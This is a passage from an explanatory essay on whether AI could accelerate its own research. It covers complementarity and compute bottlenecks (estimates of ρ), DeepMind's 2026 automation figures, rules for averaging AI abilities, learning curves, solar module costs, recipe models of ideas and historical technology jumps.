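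AI has much more effect in this model if it takes over tasks that people now do. Infinitely capable AI that takes over a quarter of human research tasks, along with all the machine tasks, makes progress at most 4 times as fast. If it takes over 90% of the human tasks, the maximum is 225 times. A tenfold acceleration is impossible until AI does roughly half of the human tasks, however capable it is at those tasks. If AI does 60% of them, being about 100 times as productive as today's machines is enough for a tenfold acceleration, and if it does 80%, about 10 times is enough.

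In the model, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. This rule applies to small improvements, and outsiders could check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking that share in AI companies as one of several measures of how far automation has gone.

Benjamin Jones offers two kinds of evidence that ρ is low. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it across hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a value near −1 for the typical field. But they compared teams of people, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, yet economics has not advanced nearly as much. This is strong evidence against simple addition, but weaker evidence for any particular value of ρ,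 because nobody knows how much economics would have advanced without computers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also treats research tasks as complements. In its model, AI that can do more kinds of task removes bottlenecks, while AI that does the same tasks more efficiently mostly adds to what is already plentiful.

Economists call tasks that limit the whole in this way "weak links". Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate their importance for the whole American economy. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Yet if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950 and machines had still improved at their historical rate, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit came from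 moving more tasks to fast-improving machines, because the other tasks soon limited the gains from better machines on tasks already automated. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to judge which tasks companies automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. These numbers are provisional. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written earlier the same month, quotes the paper as suggesting that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes much of the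 disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to weak links.

Even a modest acceleration matters a great deal over a long period. At 1.8% a year, living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years, and at 2.6% they rise about 47-fold. But these results are not entirely reassuring. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward the dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link. An AI system that excels at software and little else might do little for growth but still help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory.

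### Will computing power limit automated AI research?

If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, no human tasks would remain as weak links. But experiments would still need computing power, which companies cannot expand as quickly as they can improve software. Epoch AI argued that this could stop a software intelligence explosion early. It acknowledged that there was no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, or ρ at about −0.4. Epoch concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

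Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reconstructs the argument with equal weights, which give a maximum speed of about six times today's. He notes that published estimates for other industries imply maximums from about 2 to 100 times today's speed. Because ideas also get harder to find, progress would slow again once it neared the maximum.

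Davidson's main objection is that the estimates come from conditions unlike an intelligence explosion. In typical studies, the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but an explosion would increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. In the CES function, doubling labour raises output by a factor of 1.41 when ρ is 0, 1.40 when it is −0.2 and 1.38 when it is −0.4. Hardly any data set could distinguish these increases, yet output has no ceiling in the first case and ceilings of 32 and 6 times its initial level in the other two.

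Most estimates also cover short periods, and longer studies find weaker bottlenecks. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't use them well until it reorganises. That might take a company years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise their research in days or weeks. He also points out that the economic data show the effect of adding more workers, not cleverer ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they are more relevant to AI research than manufacturing data is.

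Another objection is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means to run them. If better software halves the computing power that an experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many, so both inputs would grow during an explosion. A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, and that they grow as the models do, so a company can still run only the same number. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is a good point about the world as a whole, but a weaker one about any single company, which could have kept up its number of large experiments by increasing its budget.

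The formula's symmetry causes a further difficulty for low values of ρ. If unlimited labour can speed up progress by at most six times, then unlimited computing power with a fixed number of researchers has the same limit. Computing power for AI experiments has grown by several orders of magnitude more than the research workforce since 2012, so labour should have become a severe bottleneck and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on chips, but that share has grown. The difficulty mostly disappears if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments instead of total computing power, because that number has changed much less.

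Davidson also finds it implausible that unlimited, superhumanly intelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given how much they could do by designing better experiments, stopping failures early and learning from small runs. And only one approach to improving AI has to escape the bottleneck. If ten approaches need large experiments and an eleventh does not, researchers can switch to the eleventh. Progress would then depend on the best approach rather than the scarcest factor, although nobody has shown that such an approach exists and would go far enough.

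Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The table suggests that computing power would then matter little at first and a great deal later. With ρ at −0.2 and 0 respectively, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress 6 and 10 times as fast, while a millionfold increase makes it 24 and 1,000 times as fast. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software) by at least 100,000 in under a year. This estimate rests mainly on his judgement of what abundant researchers could achieve.

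### Measuring ρ in AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more computing power per employee when computing power gets cheaper relative to wages, the two are probably substitutes. With total computing power as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes ρ about 0.6 and leaves no ceiling.

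When they counted near-frontier experiments instead of units of computing power, they got the opposite result. Their estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, the scarcest input limits progress, and extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Both calculations use the same company behaviour but different prices. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the models grew so large. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something whose price is rising presumably can't do without it.

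Neither figure deserves much confidence. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and makes the calculation partly predict a quantity from a multiple of itself.

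The choice of input can decide whether an explosion is possible at all. Whitfill and Wu show that when labour and computing power are complements and computing power is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

Even with ρ at 0, where there is no ceiling, scarce computing power might prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate from spending that a 1% increase in computing power raises research input by about 0.67%, while a 1% increase in labour raises it by about 0.33%. If only labour grows, the ratio r that decides whether progress accelerates must be multiplied by a third. This lowers their central estimates of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, well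 below the threshold of 1. Davidson had thought that returns at ρ = 0 were comfortably high enough for an explosion, so the two sides disagree about returns as well as about whether there is a ceiling.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several developments that could weaken the bottleneck: better extrapolation from small experiments, cheaper experiments, methods that depend less on computing power, and improvements that need no experiments at all. Other innovations could strengthen it because they bring most of their benefit only in large training runs, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes. Cunningham and colleagues add that the scarce input might instead be high-quality data or the computing power needed to run the AI researchers themselves.

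Ho and Whitfill suggest an experiment that avoids much of the argument. A company could give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how many useful improvements each finds. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test requires a large run, so only a few companies could afford it.

### Google DeepMind in late 2026

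Google DeepMind has automated coding much further than the rest of its AI research. It released its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) alongside the model in October 2026. By then AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but the company had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs had gone wrong. The proportion of code changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but about 88% still needed human work.

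Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one task is limited by the share of total time that task takes. Suppose that writing code takes a quarter of the time in a research project, and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then becomes only 1.29 times as fast. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the speed of research, because it leaves out how much of the total time coding used to take.

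The figures don't rule out a modest acceleration either. The company's internal index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091). That is about what we would expect from the example, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to greater investment and more computing power. The finding of no significant acceleration also relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

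Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, gave a different impression in a Financial Times interview at the end of November. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he said AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent leap in the abilities of the company's models. He also credited that contribution with the faster pace of development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

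The interview contained no measurement to compare with the October figures, and the head of a company competing for customers and investors has reasons to describe its progress favourably. But the company had released further models by then, and its research may really have changed. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that AI models now test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate the results without human help in parts of the research process. AI agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and the company intends to increase their share. If so, AI has begun to take over the design and running of experiments, which were among the tasks that had held back research as a whole. Under any rule with strong bottlenecks, this change should matter more than raising the share of AI-written code from 75% to 100%.

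A remark by Vihan Jain, who leads the company's work on self-improvement, also hints at the balance between labour and computing power. According to iXBT, Jain said in October that the process speeds up when a team stops asking for raw chips and asks for time on Argon instead. Such requests would be useful data for estimating ρ, because they show which input researchers would rather have more of.

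### Averaging an AI system's abilities

Combining an AI system's abilities into one score requires the same choice of rule. The generalised mean of n scores is [(x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n]^(1/p), which is the CES function with equal weights and p in place of ρ. It equals the ordinary average when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) as p approaches 0. The table gives the result for a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and less on the tenth.

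| Score on the tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, scores AI models with an ordinary average. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by comparison with a well-educated adult and gives ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, a weight of 10% each. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. But GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so the geometric mean of its ten scores would be zero.

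Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposed averaging the generalised mean over all values of p from −1 to 1, so that a serious weakness lowers the score sharply without always reducing it to zero. On this measure GPT-5 scored 24%, less than half the ordinary average of the same test results.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory, which is wrong for a job that lasts several weeks. A geometric mean gives the same zero to a system with one gap and a system with no abilities, and a system with one gap stays at zero until that gap is closed, however much it improves elsewhere. The geometric mean also depends heavily on how the testers divide up the abilities. If they had counted storing and retrieving memories as a single ability, GPT-5's zero would have disappeared. Fourati's measure is less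 extreme, but the range from −1 to 1 is also a choice.

Benjamin Jones argues that the rule should depend on what the system is for. An ordinary average suits an exam, where each correct answer earns a mark regardless of the others. It works badly for judging whether AI can design a rocket, because one serious mistake can ruin the result. He suggests basing such scores on tests that break real research into steps, such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. Researchers could then vary how well the system performs individual steps, measure the effect on the finished work, and estimate the exponent instead of assuming it.

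## Technologies with many parts, and ideas made from other ideas

Manufacturers have recorded costs for long enough to show how a whole product improves as its parts do. T. P. Wright published a study of aircraft costs in 1936, and engineers have since found in many industries that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical figure. At that rate, the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much. This is a power law, with cost proportional to y^−α, where y is the number of items made so far and α is about 0.32 for a 20% fall. McNerney and colleagues wanted to know why costs follow this pattern and why α is larger for some technologies than for others.

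### Why linked parts slow progress

The simplest model, from John Muth, treats improvement as blind search. A product has one part, and each new design has a random cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The manufacturer keeps the cheapest design so far. After t attempts, that design costs 1/(1 + t) on average, which is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. If the current cost is c, a new design has probability c of being cheaper, and a cheaper design costs c/2 on average. Each improvement therefore cuts the cost by a similar proportion, but takes about twice as many attempts as the one before.

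Philip Auerswald and colleagues extended this to products with many interacting parts. The simulated cost curves sometimes looked like power laws. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model enough to derive a formula. In their version, an engineer picks a part at random and redesigns it, which also changes the cost of every part that depends on it. The engineer keeps the redesign only if it lowers the total cost, though some parts may become more expensive.

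Suppose a machine has two parts, a motor and a gearbox, and redesigning a part gives it a random cost between 0 and 100 dollars. If the parts are separate, the engineer can redesign one without changing the other, but if they are linked, redesigning either one gives both a new random cost.

| Machine | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average saving when it does | Average saving per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
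| Separate parts at $20 each | 20% | $10 | $2 |
| Linked parts at $20 each | 8% | $13.33 | $1.07 |
| Separate parts at $2 each | 2% | $1 | 2 cents |
| Linked parts at $2 each | 0.08% | $1.33 | 0.1 cents |

Both machines become harder to improve as they become cheaper. When cost falls tenfold, the average saving per attempt falls a hundredfold for the machine with separate parts and a thousandfold for the one with linked parts.

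If each redesign changes d parts, the chance that it lowers the cost is proportional to c^d, where c is the current cost. Each success removes a similar fraction of the cost, so the average fall per attempt is proportional to c^(d+1). The cost therefore eventually follows t^(−1/d), where t is the number of attempts. Doubling the attempts then cuts the cost by 50% when d is 1, 29% when it is 2, 21% when it is 3 and 16% when it is 4. More generally, the cost follows t^(−α), with α = 1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part and equals 1 in these examples.

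The exponent depends on how many parts affect one another, not on the total number of parts. A product with more parts takes longer to settle into the trend, but a thousand parts in separate groups of five will eventually improve faster than ten parts that all affect one another. Halving the cost takes about 32 times as many attempts with the groups of five and about 1,000 times as many with the ten connected parts. In Benzell and Brynjolfsson's example, dividing a watch into modules reduced its points of failure, and it should therefore also make the watch easier to improve.

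In real designs, some parts have many more links than others. A part can become cheaper when engineers redesign it or another part that affects it, and its long-run progress depends on whichever of these redesigns affects the fewest parts. The product as a whole eventually improves only as fast as its slowest-improving part.

McNerney and colleagues simulated several seven-part designs to see how smoothly their costs would fall. In one, four parts tied as the slowest to improve. Their lucky and unlucky periods partly cancelled, so the total cost fell steadily. In another, a single part improved much more slowly than the rest and came to account for most of the cost, so the total stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply whenever that part improved. A design with many parts therefore improves smoothly only if several of them share the remaining cost.

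The model treats attempts at improvement as random, so it leaves out what engineers know. It also keeps the links between parts fixed, although redesigns often change them. The model is hard to test because a 20% fall in cost per doubling implies that γd is about 3, which could mean either three linked parts of ordinary difficulty or one very difficult part. The paper proposes comparing engineers' maps of the links between a product's parts with the product's cost history, but does not do so.

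Progress that follows a power law in the number of attempts is exponential over time only if attempts grow exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 11% a year. If a factory instead makes the same number each year, the first doubling after year ten takes ten years and the next takes twenty, so progress slows. In practice, it is hard to tell whether progress follows a power law in cumulative production or an exponential in time. An earlier comparison quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019) found that forecasts based on cumulative production were the most accurate, with forecasts based on time close behind.

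### Where the savings in solar modules came from

One such decline that has been studied in detail is in the cost of solar modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) report that the cost per watt fell from $29.07 in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025) puts the total fall since the 1970s at more than 99%.

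The method starts with an equation for the cost of making a module. In simplified form, it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per module × yield),

where yield is the share of output that is not faulty. The equation uses both addition and multiplication. The three costs add, but better efficiency or yield reduces all of them by the same proportion. Each cost is also a product. For example, the cost of silicon is its price multiplied by the amount used.

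Kavlak and colleagues divided the fall in each of the three costs among the variables, in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each variable changed that cost. Between 1980 and 2001, the silicon cost per watt fell from $10.88 to $0.56, a factor of 19. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a module converts to electricity, rose from 8% to 13%, a factor of 1.6. The logarithm of 1.6 is about 16% of the logarithm of 19, so efficiency gets credit for 16% of the $10.32 saving, or $1.69. Its shares of the other two savings bring its total to $5.96. The table gives the results for every variable.

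| Change | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers (slices of silicon) | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

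No single change accounts for as much as a quarter of the total fall in cost. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this even spread may help explain why the cost fell steadily. This fits the component model's prediction for products whose costs are not concentrated in one part that improves slowly.

The evenness depends partly on Kavlak and colleagues' choice of equation. Gregory Nemet had earlier attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories, compared with their 8%, and found that most of the savings came from factory size and efficiency. He assumed that every cost depended on factory size, whereas Kavlak and colleagues exempted materials.

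Measuring savings in dollars also gives most of the weight to the early years, because $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001. Cost fell by a factor of 7.1 before 2001 and 3.8 afterwards. If we weight the two periods by these proportional falls, larger factories and higher efficiency each account for about a fifth of the total. These shares would be more useful than the dollar figures for forecasting next year's percentage fall.

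The study also grouped the changes by the kind of effort behind them. It attributed 59% of the fall to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, meaning small gains from repeating routine production. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement of which effort caused which change.

### Eighty-one innovations

Each row of the table combines many separate inventions. Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), in *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, searched papers and patents and consulted industry experts to identify 81 innovations since 1970 that affected the cost of a complete solar installation. About half concerned the modules. The rest concerned everything else, such as mounting frames, permits and inverters, which convert a panel's current into the kind that homes use.

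Many innovations in solar technology came from other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics. Chipmakers had already developed a way to pull single crystals from molten silicon. The method of printing metal contacts onto cells came from makers of electronic circuits, although solar companies had to develop new silver pastes because most existing ones did not suit silicon. Other ideas came from metallurgy, glassmaking, construction and the petroleum industry, and city governments introduced faster permitting. The solar industry itself developed several innovations, including cells cut in half and software for assessing sites remotely.

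The count of 81 innovations depends on what counts as one innovation, just as a count of key ideas in Sandberg's model depends on what counts as one idea. Kavlak and colleagues treated the crystal-pulling method as one innovation, although it involved several distinct improvements. They did not rely on the number for their main conclusions.

The sizes of the 81 contributions are mostly unknown, except for that of wire sawing, which replaced an older method of slicing silicon. Applied to a typical module of 1980, it would have cut the cost from about $29 to $24 per watt, with 88% of the saving coming from using less silicon. That is a very large effect for one innovation out of 81, partly because silicon was so expensive in 1980. The saving took years to achieve. Early wire saws were slow with thin wafers, which were harder to handle and lowered the yield, and the saws' consumable supplies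 cost more than the old saw's until the mid-1990s.

The 81 contributions were also not independent. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies relied on wafers that chipmakers had rejected. Then solar demand outgrew this supply and the price of silicon surged. A stagnant chip industry would have held back many solar innovations at once. Based on the variables that outside industries affected most directly, the 2018 study estimated that those industries accounted for no more than about 23% of the fall in module costs.

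### A steady trend from curves that level off

A single method's performance usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as the method nears its limit, so its graph is S-shaped. A series of such methods can nevertheless produce steady exponential growth. If each new method eventually multiplies performance by 10, and another one begins every five years, performance grows tenfold every five years, or by about 58% a year.

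The trend is smoother when the curves overlap more. If the logarithm of each method's gain follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve and takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its final value, the overall growth rate stays within 1% of its average. If each takes five years, the growth rate varies by about 20% either way. If each takes two and a half years, it swings between about a fifth of the average and more than twice the average. A smooth trend is therefore evidence that several methods were improving at the same time, but not that any of them can keep improving for long.

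Overlap explains the smoothness but not the exponential growth. In this example, the first method raises performance from 1 to 10, a gain of 9 units, while the second must add 90 units and the third 900. If each method added 9 units instead, the same series of S-curves would produce a straight line. The forecaster still needs a reason to expect that gains will multiply and that new methods will keep arriving on time.

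### Putting error bars on a trend

Technologies improve faster in some years than in others, even when the long-run trend is smooth. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used these fluctuations to estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant amount μ plus a random shock. Each shock multiplies the cost by some factor, and its effect remains in every later year.

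If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their total over T years has a variance of σ²T. The forecaster must also estimate μ from past data. With m years of data, the estimate has a standard error of σ/√m a year, which adds up to σT/√m after T years. Combining the two sources of error gives

variance of the forecast = σ²(T + T²/m).

The first term dominates at short range, and the second takes over once the forecast looks further ahead than the data goes back.

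Suppose a cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 25 years (μ = −0.10), with σ = 0.15. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost. The logarithm of the cost in ten years has a standard deviation of 0.56, so the 95% range runs from a third of the central forecast to three times it, or about 12% to 110% of today's cost. The range is a factor of about 2 either way at five years and nearly 6 at twenty.

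The same calculation can estimate the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. If this technology now costs twice as much as a rival whose price never changes, it has about a 71% chance of being cheaper in ten years. Extending the trend line would give only a date for the crossover, seven years from now, and not its probability.

Farmer and Lafond fitted the model to 53 technologies. They allowed neighbouring years' shocks to be correlated, which widens the error bars. If each year's shock has a correlation of 0.4 with the next year's and none with later ones, the standard deviation of the total of ten years' shocks is about 31% higher than if they were independent. They also rescaled the forecast errors to compare different technologies over different periods. This helps a great deal because one technology's history contains very few separate ten-year forecasts.

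These error bars assume that μ does not change. They allow for random variation around a trend and for errors in measuring it, but not for a new method that permanently changes the rate of improvement.

### Combining old ideas

New methods often combine existing ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, brought together movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. The economist Martin Weitzman based a model of growth on such combinations in 1998, as Charles Jones (2022) explains in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. In this model, the number of possible combinations grows so quickly that it soon stops limiting growth, which depends instead on how many of them people can process.

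Suppose researchers have 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs, and one pair in a hundred gives a new idea. If they could test every pair, they would soon have about 150 ideas and 11,000 pairs, and progress would accelerate. But if they can test only 1,000 pairs a year, testing becomes the bottleneck, and they gain ten ideas a year whether 5,000 pairs remain untested or 5 million.

Most combinations are also useless. The economist George Akerlof is said to have compared them to "chicken ice cream". Charles Jones therefore treats each combination, or recipe, as a random draw from a distribution of productivities and assumes the economy uses only the best recipe so far. After K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the record is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. The distribution determines how much better the new record is likely to be.

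The table compares three distributions. In the bell curve, the standard deviation is 30% of the mean. In the exponential distribution, each unit increase in a value reduces the chance of exceeding it by the same proportion. In the power law, which has a much heavier tail, the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x². Each entry is the median of the best draw divided by the median of a single draw.

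| Number of draws | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10.5 | 27 |
| 1 million | 2.4 | 20.5 | 849 |
| 1 billion | 2.8 | 30.4 | 27,000 |

Making a thousand times as many draws adds about 10 to the best result from an exponential distribution, but multiplies the best result from the power law by about 32. After ten draws, though, the exponential distribution's best result is higher, so a field's first few successes are weak evidence of which kind of tail it has.

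Muth's model of a one-part product has a heavy tail when designs are measured by product per dollar instead of cost. If a design's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the amount of product per dollar exceeds x with probability 1/x, an even heavier power law than the one in the table. Linking more parts makes this tail thinner. The model also assumes costs can come arbitrarily close to zero. If raw materials set a minimum cost, the tail and progress both end at that cost.

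Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that if the number of draws grows exponentially, steady exponential growth in productivity requires a power-law tail. Charles Jones found that thin tails are enough if the draws are combinations of ingredients. If a recipe can include or omit each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, so 10, 20 and 40 ingredients give about a thousand, a million and a trillion. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the best recipe is about 10.5, 20.5 and 40.5 times as good as the median one. Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the best result, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too.

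The result depends on the shape of the distribution's tail. With a bell curve, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients, while with a lognormal distribution, growth accelerates without limit. An idea whose value is the product of many independent factors would have a roughly lognormal value. Unless researchers examine far fewer combinations than the model assumes, the model would therefore predict explosive growth, which has not occurred historically.

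Patents provide some evidence about the tail. If it follows a power law, each new record is a large proportional improvement, and a constant number of records a year can sustain growth. With a thin tail, records are small improvements, so their number has to keep rising. The United States granted its own inventors about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fitted Kortum's model. By 2019 the number was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors, but economic growth had not accelerated to match. Changes in patent law explain some of the rise, but a separate count of breakthrough patents, identified by analysing their text, also increased more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. This is evidence for many small ideas rather than a few large ones, though the breakthrough count barely changed between 1950 and 1980.

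The main difficulty, as Weitzman's model emphasised, is that no laboratory can test every combination. Adding one ingredient to a set of 40 creates another trillion recipes. Jones replies that experts can immediately dismiss most bad combinations, as chess grandmasters do with bad moves, and that only the genuinely new ideas need much time.

The draws are also unlikely to be independent, because recipes with many ingredients in common should perform similarly. Jones expects the result to hold if such correlations fade quickly, but leaves the question to later work. Strong correlation is not a problem in the simple case where a recipe's value is the sum of its ingredients' values. The best recipe then contains every useful ingredient and no harmful ones. Its value still grows in proportion to N, and researchers can find the recipe by testing ingredients one at a time. The search becomes difficult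 when ingredients interact, as in the component model.

### How often progress jumps

The research group AI Impacts collected historical jumps in technology to inform the dispute about whether AI will make one. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a technology improves by 2 units a year and was at 600 units five years ago, a new version that reaches 800 represents 100 years of progress in 5, which is a jump of 95 years.

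AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, including 39 of at least a hundred years. Many of these were departures from trends too irregular to extend with confidence. Only ten events caused a jump of over a hundred years from a clear trend, and 12 of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

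The true rate for technology in general is probably much lower. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the group collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps, partly by asking on social media and offering a reward, and then investigated those with usable data. Because the group was deliberately looking for jumps and had no formal procedure for choosing cases, it treats its figures as a loose upper limit.

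The size of a jump also depends on the trend the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. This was roughly 400 years of progress if ships had been growing exponentially. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the size of warships had been accelerating along a steeper curve, and against that curve the jump was only 11 or 13 years of progress.

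Katja Grace asks whether trends that depend on more parts are smoother, but the survey did not count parts and leaves the question open. Some of its results suggest that they are. Sixteen trends measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and had 73 jumps between them. Six measured something closer to a product's overall performance, which usually depends on several features, and had only two jumps, neither of them large. The capacity of communication cables and the ratings of chess programs also improved smoothly. But trends in basic physics, which might seem to have the fewest parts, were not especially prone to jumps.

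The large jumps suggest why a technology with many parts can still depart from its trend. Over about a thousand years, engineers raised the power of explosives, weight for weight, from about half that of TNT to twice it. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They replaced the whole design of a chemical explosive with one that used a different source of energy, rather than improving its parts. The component model does not allow for such a change because the design always keeps the same parts and links.

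Gradual progress in the parts can also produce a jump if the outcome has a threshold. Aeroplanes steadily gained speed and range after 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew about 1,600 miles without stopping. That crossing was around four times as fast as the best ocean liner's. The record jumped because years of progress in speed could not affect it until aeroplanes had enough range.

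Jumps often accompanied lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She made this observation quickly and thought it needed checking, but it suggests that anyone using Farmer and Lafond's error bars after a jump may have the wrong value of μ as well as the wrong starting point.

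Forecasters could have predicted some of these jumps by tracking the new technology separately. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and Grace argues that anyone comparing the two in the early 1950s could have predicted a leap in the speed of intercontinental weapons once rockets had enough range. Past speeds for crossing the Atlantic gave no sign of this leap, because until 1957 they all came from ships or aeroplanes.

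## Whether AI progress comes from many small contributions or a few large ones

About a third of the trends that AI Impacts examined contained a large jump, and AI progress could have one too. If AI progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, no laboratory gains much from any one of them, and a forecaster can extend the trend with some confidence. If it consists of a few large improvements, the next could come at any time and might put one laboratory far ahead of the rest.

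### The argument for smooth progress

The argument that AI will advance smoothly has four premises: there are many contributions, each is small, they are roughly independent, and their effects multiply. When effects multiply, their logarithms add, so the central limit theorem applies to the sum of the logarithms, and lucky and unlucky contributions partly cancel.

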